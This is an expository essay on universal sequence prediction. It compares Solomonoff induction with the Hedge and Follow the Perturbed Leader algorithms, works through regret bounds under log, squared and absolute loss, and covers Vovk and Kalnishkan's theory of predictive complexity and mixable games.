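The serious threat is a source that opposes M in every round, and no such source is computable. Yudkowsky regarded these sources as exceptional and expected good beliefs to lead to good decisions in all other cases. Hutter's theorem confirms this expectation for computable sources, since it turns a bound on log loss into a bound on any bounded loss.

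Slepnev found the argument convincing at first sight, but objected that it needs a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds, to justify calling hostile worlds rare. This prior would have to cover uncomputable worlds too.

Every source in the mixture makes the contradicting sequence extremely improbable. A source with weight 2⁻²⁰, for instance, gives the first 1,000 bits of the sequence a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. The sequence is therefore rare if the source is computable, but computable priors can't settle whether that assumption holds.

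Experience doesn't rule out hostile sequences either. Even if we have never met one, concluding that we won't is itself an induction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the general point with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we learn that such a function leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Among all the functions that fit, equally many send 0 to each of the 19 possible values. We therefore need some assumption before we see the data, and past success with other functions can't replace it, because predicting the next function from earlier ones is a problem of the same kind.

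### Berry's paradox and a prior over everything

Slepnev doubted that the required prior exists because of the argument Dai had used to open the 2009 discussion. Dai was replying to Abram Demski, who wanted a universal prior to allow for an uncomputable universe.

Berry's paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twelve words", which seems to define that integer in eleven. Dai's argument, outlined earlier, uses the first object x to which a prior P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑3). This x has a short description despite its tiny probability. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, each an exponent of the one below.

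Demski first suggested that the description of x might be ill-defined. The logician Alfred Tarski had avoided similar paradoxes by arranging languages in levels, where each language can define truth only for those below it. A description that refers to all levels belongs to none of them. Dai answered that for any particular well-defined P, the description of x is also well-defined and is at most one level above P. Demski agreed that this easily defeats any specific candidate for P. A prior meant to cover all levels would not be well-defined.

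Demski also objected that probability might depend on more than description length. He asked whether the argument had to assume that it depends on description length alone, or only that a universal prior dominates all others. Dai replied with the version described under the log-score game, which needs only dominance.

Demski also allowed that a good theory might accept the paradox and explain why it is harmless. He read Yudkowsky as defending Solomonoff's distribution in this way, on the grounds that any prior we use must be approximated by computation and so can't strictly dominate Solomonoff's. Demski still hoped for a prior with further advantages, such as the ability to recognise a halting oracle in the world if the evidence were strong enough.

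Dai's argument rules out a definable prior that dominates all the others, but Slepnev's objection doesn't require one that strong. We could choose a language rich enough to define M, weight the sources it can describe by the length of their descriptions, and ask how much weight hostile sources get. That weight could matter in principle, because "the sequence that always contradicts M" is a fairly short description in such a language. If this sequence had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it would add at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ errors per round to the Solomonoff player's expected regret, however long the game.

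That effect is far too small to matter, but a different language could give hostile sources a much larger weight. More generally, if someone gives a total probability of q to sources outside the mixture, those sources can add at most q to the expected regret per round. For q = 1%, they add at most 10,000 expected errors in a million calls. Yudkowsky's position is therefore reasonable for anyone who already considers hostile sources improbable. Dai's argument makes it hard to show that everyone should consider them improbable, because every definable prior leaves out possibilities to which a richer prior would give substantial weight.

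## Calling the next bit at random

For every deterministic player, some sequence makes all its calls wrong. If the player instead uses a private coin to randomize each call, an opponent who knows the player's method knows the probability of each call, but not which call the player will make.

### Drawing the call from M's forecast

The simplest way to randomize is to draw each call from M's forecast, so if M gives a 1 probability 0.7, the player calls 1 with probability 0.7. This works well on the contradicting sequence. If the fair coin again has weight 2⁻¹⁰, the amounts by which M's probabilities for the actual bits fall short of 1/2 are at most about 3.5 when summed over all rounds. The player therefore expects at most 5,004 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while the deterministic player makes 10,000.

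The same player does badly on an ordinary biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and M has learned this. The player calls heads in 60% of the rounds and tails in the rest, so it is right with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Always calling heads is right 60% of the time. Over 10,000 tosses, the player makes about 4,800 mistakes, while someone who always calls heads makes about 4,000. The gap grows in proportion to the number of tosses.

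This policy is usually called probability matching. Hutter calculates its error rate in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. If the likelier bit has probability y, matching is wrong with probability 2y(1 − y), while calling the likelier bit is wrong with probability 1 − y. Matching therefore makes up to twice as many mistakes, and the ratio is closest to two when the source is nearly predictable. At y = 0.99, the two error rates are 1.98% and 1%. Hutter thinks a factor of two may be good enough for some purposes, especially if the total number of errors is finite, but unacceptable for others.

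### Christiano's proposal and the Hedge algorithm

In the 2011 discussion of Slepnev's games, the computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed using the coin differently. The player keeps a weight for every computable strategy, adjusts the weights according to what the strategies earn, and picks a strategy at random in each round. Christiano had already said in the comments on *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* that M does only a constant worse than this method, but he later said he hadn't realised then how much the games differed.

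Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had analysed the method in 1997 under the name Hedge. It works as follows:

1. Each strategy starts with a weight w, such as 2⁻ᴷ for a strategy with a K-bit description.
2. In each round, the player draws a strategy with probability proportional to its current weight and makes the call that this strategy makes.
3. When the bit appears, the player multiplies the weight of every strategy that was wrong by e^(−η) and leaves the other weights alone.

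The positive number η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, each mistake reduces a strategy's weight by about 10%. A strategy that starts with weight w has weight w × e^(−ηL) after L mistakes. Multiplying by e^(η/2) for every dollar won and by e^(−η/2) for every dollar lost would give the same probabilities, because only the ratios between weights matter. If a strategy randomizes its own calls, its loss in a round is the probability that its call is wrong.

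Suppose the only strategies are always calling 1, with weight 1/4, and always calling 0, with weight 3/4. Suppose also that η = ln 2, so each mistake halves the weight of the strategy that made it. The player calls 1 with probability 0.25 in the first round. If the bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the probability of calling 1 is 0.40, 0.57, 0.40 and 0.57 in the next four rounds. The player's expected number of mistakes over the five rounds is 2.95, while the strategy that always calls 1 makes one.

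Copying whichever strategy has the best record would be simpler, but it can be wrong every time. Hutter and Poland's *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights* gives an example in which the lead keeps changing and the leader is always wrong. With the two constant callers, a player who copies the leader makes the same calls as the Laplace player and so loses every round on 101010…, while each constant caller is right half the time. A weighted majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* notes that the original 1989 version predicted deterministically and necessarily made twice as many errors as the best strategy.

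### How far Hedge can fall behind

The proof follows the total weight W of all the strategies, which is at most 1 at the start. Let L be the number of mistakes that a rival with starting weight w makes in T rounds. The rival's own weight is part of the total, so at the end

W ≥ w × e^(−ηL).

This is the dominance argument from the log-score game with mistakes in place of log loss.

The total also can't stay high if Hedge often makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that Hedge's call is wrong in a given round. The strategies that are wrong in that round then hold a share p of the total weight, so the update multiplies W by 1 − p + p × e^(−η). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, states that

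1 − p + p × e^(−η) ≤ e^(−ηp + η²/8).

For p = 1/2 and η = 0.1, the two sides agree to six decimal places. The term η²/8 is η²/2 times 1/4, the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have.

Let E be Hedge's expected number of mistakes, which is the sum of the values of p. Multiplying the inequalities for all T rounds gives W ≤ e^(−ηE + η²T/8). Combining this with the lower bound on W, taking logarithms and dividing by η, we get

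E − L ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8.

The bound holds on every sequence, computable or not. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term, because Hedge needs fewer rounds to find a good strategy. But it increases the second term, because Hedge reacts more strongly to mistakes that may be bad luck.

Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains where the two terms come from. The quantity −(ln W)/η is the mix loss, and for any kind of loss it exceeds the rival's total loss by at most ln(1/w)/η. Under log loss with η = 1, the Bayesian mixture's loss equals the mix loss, so the regret is at most the constant ln(1/w). In the dollar game, no player can achieve the mix loss in general, and Hedge's expected loss may exceed it by up to η/8 per round.

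### Setting the learning rate

For a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰, ln(1/w) is about 13.9. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate for this rival is √(8 × 13.9/10,000), or about 0.105. Both terms of the bound are then about 132, so in expectation Hedge makes at most about 263 more mistakes than the rival. This amounts to 526 dollars, or about 5 cents per round.

This rate assumes that the player knows the rival's weight in advance. A player who doesn't can set η to √(8/T), which is about 0.028. The bound is then

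(1 + ln(1/w)) × √(T/8),

or about 525 mistakes. For a more complicated rival of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference is larger, with about 589 mistakes for the tuned rate and 2,486 for the untuned one.

The bound on how far Hedge falls behind the best computable strategy grows with the square root of T, rather than staying "within a constant" as Christiano wrote and Slepnev repeated. With the tuned learning rate, it rises from 263 at 10,000 rounds to about 2,630 at a million, while the average per round falls from 2.6% to 0.26%. No method achieves slower growth in general for bounded losses, as *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) notes, so the growth is not an artefact of the proof.

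If we fix η, Hedge's regret is at most a constant plus a small loss in every round. With η = 0.008, its regret against a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ is at most 1,733 mistakes plus one for every 1,000 rounds. Slepnev later described the guarantee this way and added that the constant goes to infinity as the loss per round goes to zero.

Hutter and Poland found a way to avoid tuning to one rival. They group the strategies by description length and run a separate player for each group, with a learning rate suited to that group. A top-level player then treats these players as its strategies. We can do the same with Hedge by giving the group of K-bit strategies a top-level weight of 1/(K(K + 1)) and using the untuned rate at the top. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 512 mistakes for a 20-bit rival and 950 for a 100-bit one. The extra level barely lowers the bound for the simpler rival but cuts it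 by more than half for the complicated one.

Hutter and Poland apply this hierarchy to Follow the Perturbed Leader, a relative of Hedge that goes back to a 1957 algorithm by James Hannan. It gives each strategy a penalty for its complexity and a random bonus, then copies the one with the best adjusted record. A learning rate of 1/√t in round t can be set without knowing the rival or the length of the game, and it keeps regret to at most (k + 2)√T, where k is ln(1/w). The hierarchy reduces this bound to the order of √(kT). One application they name is the class of all computable predictors. To their knowledge, nobody had proved such bounds before for infinitely many strategies with arbitrary weights and an adaptive learning rate.

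AdaHedge is a version of Hedge that adjusts its own rate. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a bound for it on a finite list of strategies with unequal weights. In the dollar game, AdaHedge's regret is at most 1.12 × (1 + ln(1/w)) × √T, or about 1,660 mistakes in the example. This is three times the bound for the untuned rate, but the player no longer needs to know T.

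When many strategies have equal weights, not knowing T barely increases the regret bound. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) describes a recent algorithm whose regret against n such strategies is close to √(t ln(n)/2) after every round t. This is the bound for tuned Hedge, apart from a factor that tends to 1 as n grows. Hutter and Poland had observed that not knowing the right rate usually increases the bound by a factor of √2.

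The bound also improves if several strategies do well. If 1,024 strategies of weight 2⁻³⁰ make equally few mistakes, their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, and tuned Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds is 263 mistakes instead of 322. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) discusses such bounds, which compare a player with the average of a group of strategies, and algorithms that achieve them for all group sizes at once.

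### Why Bayesian weights are the wrong weights

Bayes's rule weights forecasters by their past log loss, so it is exponential weighting with η = 1, as Sterkenburg points out. Hedge puts the number of mistakes in the exponent instead, which can reverse the ranking of two forecasters.

Suppose forecaster A always gives each bit probability 1/2 and calls the next bit at random. Forecaster B picks a bit in every round and gives it probability 0.999, but is right in only 89% of rounds. Both start with the same weight, and Hedge uses η = 0.1.

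| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss per round | 1 bit | about 1.10 bits |
| Mistakes in 1,000 rounds | 500 | 110 |
| Bayesian weight after 1,000 rounds, relative to A's | 1 | about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Hedge weight after 1,000 rounds, relative to A's | 1 | about 9 × 10¹⁶ |

B gains almost 1 bit on A whenever it is right, but loses about 10 bits whenever it is wrong. In dollars, a mistake costs B no more than it would cost any other predictor. B wins an average of 78 cents per round, while A breaks even.

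A Bayesian mixture of A and B soon gives B very little weight. The mixture's forecasts approach 1/2, so a player who draws calls at random from them is wrong about half the time. A player who always calls the likelier bit does better, because A gives both bits probability 1/2 and B's remaining weight, however small, decides every call. But suppose A instead assigns probability 0.501 to a 1 in every round, and half of the bits are 1s. After about 90 rounds, B typically has too little weight to change which bit the mixture favors. The player then always calls 1 and is also wrong half the time.

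M also contains a tempered version of B, which gives probability 0.89 to the bit that B gives 0.999. Its log loss is only 0.50 bits per round, so even if it starts with a thousandth of A's weight, it outweighs A after about 20 rounds. A player who calls the more likely bit under M then makes the same calls as B, at least if B's mistakes follow no pattern.

Tempering fixes this case but gives no general guarantee. The tempered forecaster limits M's log loss to 0.50 bits per round plus a constant. Each wrong call adds at least 1 bit to M's log loss, so this limit alone still allows M's player to be wrong in half of the rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound allows an error rate of B's 11% plus a few percentage points, depending on B's weight.

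Hedge in effect treats every strategy as equally confident. With η = 0.105, its weights are the ones Bayes's rule would produce if every strategy gave each of its calls a probability of 52.6%. No strategy can lose its weight through overconfidence, because only the number of mistakes counts.

Hedge's weights, like those in M, need not express beliefs about a source. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026), which starts exponential weights from a prior over infinitely many strategies, treats the prior as part of the algorithm, not a model of the costs. A Bayesian player can also achieve Hedge's rate by reasoning about the payoffs. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) proves this for Thompson sampling, which draws a possible course of the game from the player's beliefs and acts as if it were true.

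### Two kinds of average

Hutter compared his bounds for the Solomonoff player with those for expert advice, the branch of machine learning that Hedge belongs to. Suppose there are N strategies or sources with equal weights, and the best rival makes L mistakes. An expert-advice bound that Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues published in 1997 limits the regret to

2.8 ln N + 4√(L ln N),

while Hutter's general bound, with D = ln N, is

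2 ln N + 2√(L ln N).

For N = 2²⁰ and L = 2,500, the limits are about 783 and 400 mistakes.

The formulas have the same form, but the expert-advice bound holds on any sequence and only against the strategies on the list. Hutter's bound holds against any rival, but only on average and for a source in the mixture. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also points out that the Bayesian player averages over the bits the source might produce, while a randomised player averages over its own coin tosses. This favours Hedge, because a player can choose its own fair coin but can't ensure that nature is computable.

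Hutter and Poland later proved a bound for Follow the Perturbed Leader that holds on every sequence and matches the Bayesian bound except for the leading constant. They took this as a sign that the constant could be improved too.

Both bounds depend on the rival's mistakes and not on the number of rounds, which makes them much stronger against a good rival. Hedge has a similar property. Its total weight shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−p(1 − e^(−η))) in each round, which leads to

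E ≤ (ηL + ln(1/w))/(1 − e^(−η)).

If a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ is never wrong, Hedge with η = 0.105 makes at most 139 mistakes in expectation, however long the game lasts.

### Luck, and an opponent who sees the coin

The number of mistakes Hedge makes depends on its coin tosses, with a standard deviation of at most 50 over 10,000 rounds. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) states alongside the bound for Hedge, there is at most a 1% chance that this number differs from its expected value by more than 326. In the tuned example, Hedge therefore has at least a 99% chance of making at most 589 more mistakes than the rival.

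This calculation requires a fresh draw in every round. Follow the Perturbed Leader would have the same expected loss on a fixed sequence if it drew its random bonuses only once, before the game. But Hutter and Poland warn that an opponent who adapts to the player's calls might then work out the bonuses and make the player lose heavily. A single draw also protects much less against bad luck.

If Hedge makes a fresh random draw for each call, its bound holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, the weights and all past calls. The opponent does the most damage in any round by choosing the bit that Hedge is less likely to call. Hedge's expected number of mistakes is then at least 5,000 in 10,000 rounds, but by the bound for the tuned rate, any rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ makes at least 4,737. The opponent can therefore keep Hedge's results poor only by giving all the simple rivals poor results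 too.

If the opponent also sees the current toss, it knows each call and can make it wrong. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who uses expert-advice methods to justify induction, has objected to randomisation because it presupposes that events are independent of the player's choice. He prefers to score the average success of a group of players. Sterkenburg considers the objection valid, but finds it simpler to let one player state a probability and score that probability by its distance from the bit.

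In money, this means dividing the dollar between the two bits, as in the betting game. The player is then certain to get what the random call would earn on average. Dividing the bet requires no coin and leaves the opponent nothing to discover, but Slepnev's third game forbids it.

### Lists that no program can complete

Putnam's argument also applies to a computable player who randomises with a private coin. The same construction uses the player's call probabilities to generate a sequence on which the player is wrong in at least 49% of the rounds on average, while a rival who runs the program for that sequence is never wrong. Hedge over all computable strategies must therefore be uncomputable, like M.

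A computable version exists for any list of strategies that a program can produce. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) divides the game into blocks, where block k lasts 2ᵏ rounds and uses only the first k strategies. Hedge restarts in each block with equal weights and a suitable learning rate. In block 20, which lasts about a million rounds, Hedge makes on average at most about 1,250 more mistakes than any of the 20 strategies. But the twentieth strategy is not used until about a million rounds have passed, and Hedge's guarantee against it does not cover those rounds.

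Sterkenburg had raised a similar difficulty for Schurz. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that a justification of induction needs a kind of optimality that still holds as the pool of strategies grows. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, cites this criticism together with Arnold's doubts about optimality in an infinite setting. Growing blocks answer part of Sterkenburg's criticism, since each new strategy eventually gets a guarantee, but a good strategy may arrive after most of the game is over.

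Slepnev hoped for a randomised player that would be best within its own class, as M is among the lower semicomputable semimeasures. By his account, Hedge over the lower semicomputable randomised strategies isn't lower semicomputable. He left out several pages of algebra, and in the discussion he allowed that he might have missed a proof that it is. The likely obstacle is the division by the total weight, since M's forecasts are also ratios and aren't lower semicomputable either. This doesn't affect M's dominance in the log-score game, because M's total loss depends only on M(x), which a program can approximate from below, whereas Hedge's total loss depends on the ratios in every round.

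## The squared-error score, and which games have a best universal predictor

In 2011 Slepnev also asked whether any game other than the log-score game has a player that is best within its own class, as M is. He wanted a player that falls behind each member of that class by at most a constant, but he would also have accepted a multiplicative factor that the player could bring as close to 1 as desired.

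After about a week, Slepnev had found no answer in the literature, but Vladimir Vovk, Chris Watkins, Yuri Kalnishkan and Michael Vyugin had worked out most of one between 1998 and 2004, under the name of predictive complexity. Squared error has a best universal predictor in Slepnev's sense, but the dollar game doesn't.

### A cap on winnings

Slepnev's formal version concerns the dollar game. Let G(x) be a player's total winnings after the string x. G starts at 0 and rises by at most a dollar per round, and the average of G(x0) and G(x1) is at most G(x). These functions resemble the supermartingales of the betting game, except that they can be negative and their gains per round are capped. Slepnev asked whether, among the functions that a program can approximate from below, one never falls more than a constant behind any other, where the constant may depend on the other function.

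A commenter doubted it. Let F be the number of 0s minus the number of 1s. A player who always calls 0 has profit F, and a player who always calls 1 has profit −F. On a sequence of fair coin tosses, F returns to zero again and again. To keep up with both players, G must gain a dollar each time F moves further from zero. But G can't predict when F will turn back, so it is about a dollar poorer each time F returns to zero. A later comment questioned this argument because a random walk takes so long to return to zero.

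The conclusion is correct. Kalnishkan's *Predictive Complexity for Games with Finite Outcome Spaces* avoids the difficulty by averaging over fair coin tosses. The average of G is never above 0. If G were never more than C dollars behind either constant caller, it would be at least |F| − C, and the average of |F| after n tosses is about 0.8√n. So C would have to be at least about 80 dollars after 10,000 rounds and 800 dollars after a million, and no constant is large enough for every n.

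The commenter's estimate gives the same figure. In 10,000 tosses the walk is at zero about 80 times on average, and losing a dollar each time adds up to about 80 dollars. The averaging argument doesn't use computability, so it rules out every G, including those that no program can approximate.

### Forecasts as pairs of losses

Vovk and Watkins began the general theory in *Universal Portfolio Selection* (1998). It is easiest to follow if we draw each game. Every forecast has two possible losses, one if the next bit is 0 and one if it is 1, so we can plot it as a point with the first loss on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis.

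If p is the forecast probability of a 1, the squared error is p² after a 0 and (1 − p)² after a 1. The absolute loss is p after a 0 and 1 − p after a 1, which is the probability of being wrong when calling 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The absolute-loss game is therefore the dollar game with random calls, scored by expected mistakes.

| Loss | Forecast of 1/2 | Forecasts of 0 and 1 | Shape of all forecasts together |
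|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in bits | (1, 1) | (0, ∞) and (∞, 0) | curve bending towards the origin, with two endless arms |
| Squared error | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | curve bending towards the origin |
| Absolute loss | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | straight line |
| Calling a bit outright | not allowed | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | two separate points |

A superprediction is a pair of losses that some forecast equals or improves on, whichever bit appears. In the picture, the superpredictions are the points on the curve or above and to the right of it. For squared error, (0.2, 0.2) is not a superprediction, but (0.4, 0.4) is, because a forecast of 1/2 loses only 0.25 either way.

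A superloss process assigns a total loss L(x) to every string x. A program must be able to approximate L(x) from above. The two possible increases in the next round, L(x0) − L(x) and L(x1) − L(x), must also form a superprediction. The total loss of any computable strategy meets both conditions.

The converse fails, because a superloss process can lose more than any forecast needs to. We can correct this by replacing each superprediction with a forecast that does at least as well, but the resulting strategy may not be computable. The forecast depends on the difference between two values of L, and this difference is hard to approximate for the same reason that M's forecasts are.

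Predictive complexity is a superloss process K that exceeds every other superloss process by at most a constant. For log loss, the condition on the two increases becomes

2^(−L(x0)) + 2^(−L(x1)) ≤ 2^(−L(x)),

which is the definition of a semimeasure with 2^(−L) as the probability. The predictive complexity for log loss is therefore −log₂ M(x), up to a constant. Sterkenburg proves that only losses of logarithmic form depend on nothing but the probability of the whole string. Other games need superloss processes because a semimeasure doesn't determine their total loss in this direct way.

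Slepnev's functions fit the same scheme. If G is a player's winnings after n rounds, then (n − G)/2 is a superloss process for absolute loss, and Slepnev's two conditions on G together are equivalent to the condition on superpredictions. He was asking whether absolute loss has a predictive complexity.

### No computable strategy is best

Kalnishkan uses a construction similar to Putnam's to show that, for squared error, no computable strategy can match all the others. If one could, superloss processes would be unnecessary.

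For any computable strategy, we can calculate its forecast probability of a 1 to within 1/8 in each round. If the result is at least 3/8, the exact forecast is at least 1/4, so we make the next bit 0 and the strategy loses at least 1/16. If the result is below 3/8, the exact forecast is at most 1/2, so we make the next bit 1 and the strategy loses at least 1/4. After 1,000 rounds its total loss is at least 62.5. A program generates the sequence, so a rival that runs this program has no loss.

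The strategy's regret thus grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which rules out any constant and any slower-growing allowance as well.

### Mixable games

To combine strategies in a general game, we can multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss) after each round, as Hedge does. The total weight is then multiplied by the weighted average of these factors. The player's own factor can be at least as large as this average if some forecast has a small enough loss whichever bit appears.

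A game is mixable if, for some positive η, the region of superpredictions becomes convex when we replace every pair of losses (a, b) in it with (e^(−ηa), e^(−ηb)). A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Suppose one strategy is certain of a 0, another is certain of a 1, their weights are equal, and η = 2. For both squared error and absolute loss, the transformed pairs are (1, 0.135) and (0.135, 1). Their average is (0.568, 0.568), which corresponds to a loss of 0.283 whichever bit appears. A forecast of 1/2 loses only 0.25 under squared error, but under absolute loss every forecast loses at least 0.5 on one of the two bits, so none matches the average.

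Vovk and Watkins proved that every mixable game has a predictive complexity, provided that a program can list the game's superloss processes. Kalnishkan constructs such a list for log loss, squared error and absolute loss. The construction goes through all programs, each of which may output finite tables of upper bounds. It accepts a new table only if the table obeys the rule for superpredictions and is nowhere higher than the previous one. The resulting list contains every superloss process and nothing else.

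Let L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on be the processes on the list, with weights w₁, w₂, w₃. The best process is

K(x) = −(1/η) × ln(w₁e^(−ηL₁(x)) + w₂e^(−ηL₂(x)) + …).

The proof has three steps.

1. K stays close to every rival. If we drop every term except the one for a rival L of weight w, the sum gets smaller and the right-hand side gets larger. Hence K(x) ≤ L(x) + ln(1/w)/η.
2. The increases in K form a superprediction. When bit b appears, e^(−η(K(xb) − K(x))) is a weighted average of the corresponding factors for L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The weights in this average are the same for both values of b. Each process contributes a point of the transformed region, and the region is convex, so the average is also in it.
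3. A program can approximate K from above. It adds up the first hundred terms, using its current upper bounds for the losses. This makes the sum too small and K too large, and the error shrinks as the program adds more terms and improves its bounds.

K is therefore on the list that it mixes, as Slepnev required. For log loss in bits, we can set η = ln 2, so that e^(−ηa) = 2⁻ᵃ. This turns the losses back into probabilities and the formula into the definition of M, and step 1 gives the familiar bound of log₂(1/w) bits.

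### The constant for squared error

Higher values of η give smaller constants, so the best guarantee uses the largest η for which the transformed region is convex. Kalnishkan (2002), in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Predictive Complexity*, calculates the limit at each point from the slope and curvature of the loss curve. For squared error, the limit at forecast p is

1/(2p(1 − p)).

The limit is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2. The regret on every sequence, however long, is therefore at most ln(1/w)/2, which is about 6.9 for a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰. For log loss with natural logarithms, the limit is 1 at every forecast.

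Solomonoff's guarantee also allows about 6.9 plus a constant for a 20-bit source, but it applies to M's own forecasts and holds only on average.

Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, reach the same limit by another route. Suppose the player forecasts p and a rival forecasts g. If the next bit were a 1 with probability p, the average of

e^(η × (player's loss − rival's loss))

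would be at most 1 for every η up to 2. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, the inequality used in the proof for Hedge. The player adds up such terms for all the rivals, each multiplied by its weight and accumulated over the game. A result of Levin's then guarantees a forecast for which the sum doesn't rise, whichever bit appears. The sum starts at no more than 1, so no term w × e^(2 × regret) can ever exceed 1, which gives the bound.

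The forecast is easy to calculate once we have the weights. Let a be the mixture's loss in the next round if the bit is 0, and b its loss if the bit is 1. The player forecasts a 1 with probability (1 + a − b)/2. The forecast's two losses then also differ by a − b, and because the game is mixable, neither exceeds the mixture's loss for the same bit.

Forecasters A and B from the log-score game illustrate the method. A always assigns probability 0.9 to a 1, B always assigns it 0.5, and their starting weights are 1/4 and 3/4.

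| Round | Weight of A | Forecast for a 1 | Bit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.582 | 1 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.616 | 1 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.657 | 0 | 0.432 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.572 | 1 | 0.183 |
| 5 | 0.315 | 0.604 | 1 | 0.157 |

The player's total loss is 1.09, compared with 0.85 for A and 1.25 for B. The player's regret against A is 0.24, which is below the bound of ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. On the same bits, the Bayesian mixture of A and B has a total squared error of 1.12.

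### Why M does not inherit the bound

M's weight on each predictor falls as that predictor's log loss grows, but the proof for squared error needs weights that fall with squared error. The difference matters for the overconfident forecaster from the comparison with Hedge, which is 99.9% sure in every round but right only 89% of the time. A Bayesian mixture soon gives more weight to a fair coin than to this forecaster, even though the forecaster's squared error is only 0.11 per round and the coin's is 0.25.

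Once the mixture follows the coin, it loses about 0.14 more per round than the overconfident forecaster. If we start with equal weights and use the squared-error method instead, the total regret never exceeds ln(2)/2, or about 0.35.

M also contains a more cautious version of the overconfident forecaster, so it does well in this example. But its log-loss guarantee doesn't limit its squared error on every sequence. Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities of 1, 1/4, 1, 1/4 and so on to the bits that occur. After every second round, its total log loss equals the fair coin's. Its squared error is 0.5625 per pair of rounds, compared with the coin's 0.5, so its regret reaches about 31 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing. Any constant bound on M's squared-error regret would need a separate proof.

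The best process for squared error isn't a rescaled version of −log₂ M either. Kalnishkan proves that if the predictive complexities of two games differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the games have the same region of superpredictions. In the proof, a coin generates the bits, and K per round approaches the lowest expected loss any forecast can achieve. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, this is 0.97 bits for log loss, 0.24 for squared error and 0.4 for absolute loss. If two games have the same lowest expected loss for every coin, and both regions are convex, the regions must be identical.

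### Absolute loss and the square root

For absolute loss, the forecasts lie on a straight line, so the curvature is zero and no positive η works. *Mixability and the Existence of Weak Complexities* (Kalnishkan and Vyugin, 2002) therefore studies weaker guarantees, which replace the constant with a term that may grow with the number of rounds T. It proves that many games without a constant bound have one that grows like √T.

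Kalnishkan's survey proves this for every game whose losses are bounded and whose finite superpredictions form a convex region, again if a program can list the superloss processes. The construction uses the formula for K with η = 1/√t in round t and adds a small extra term in every round.

The surcharge is needed because the formula's loss can be too low for any forecast to match. If no loss exceeds 1, the formula's loss is at most η/2 below the weighted average of the strategies' losses, and a surcharge of 1/(2√t) covers this gap. Because the original region is convex, the average of the strategies' pairs of losses is a superprediction, so K still satisfies the rules. Lowering η from one round to the next can only raise K, which the definition allows.

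The surcharges add up to at most √T, and the rival's weight costs another √T × ln(1/w). The total allowance is

(1 + ln(1/w)) × √T,

or about 1,490 for a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ over 10,000 rounds. This is nearly three times the bound of 525 mistakes for Hedge with its untuned rate. Unlike Hedge, however, the process belongs to the class that it mixes. K is a sum that a program can approximate from above, and the division that troubled Slepnev enters only when we turn K into forecasts.

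The averaging argument against Slepnev's G shows that the allowance for absolute loss must grow at least in proportion to √T. Counted in mistakes rather than dollars, it must be at least about 0.4√T, or 40 over 10,000 rounds, even if the only rivals are the two constant callers. Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2002) located this boundary in *On the Absence of Predictive Complexity for Some Games*.

Slepnev's alternative, a multiplicative factor close to 1, is also available. Kalnishkan's thesis multiplies the formula for K by the smallest factor that makes its losses achievable. For absolute loss this factor is

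η/(2 ln(2/(1 + e^(−η)))),

which approaches 1 as η approaches 0. With η = 0.1, the process loses at most 2.6% more than a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰, plus about 142. With a smaller η, the percentage falls and the added constant grows.

An allowance of order √T hides real differences between sequences. Sterkenburg compares a sequence of 0s with one that has a random bit at every square-numbered position. In 10,000 rounds the second sequence contains 100 random bits, and no strategy can predict more than half of them correctly on average. The difference in loss is about 50, well within the allowance.

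Wouter Koolen suggested a refinement, which Sterkenburg describes. It changes the learning rate during the game, and its allowance is of order

√(2L × (ln(1/w) + ln ln T)),

where L is the rival's loss. If a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰ loses 100 over 10,000 rounds, this expression is about 57. It still grows like √T against rivals that lose a fixed amount per round, as the lower bound requires.

### Calling a bit outright

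When players must predict a bit without randomising, the only possible loss pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 0). A pair of losses is a superprediction only if at least one of the losses is 1 or more. The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) doesn't meet this condition, so the set of superpredictions isn't convex.

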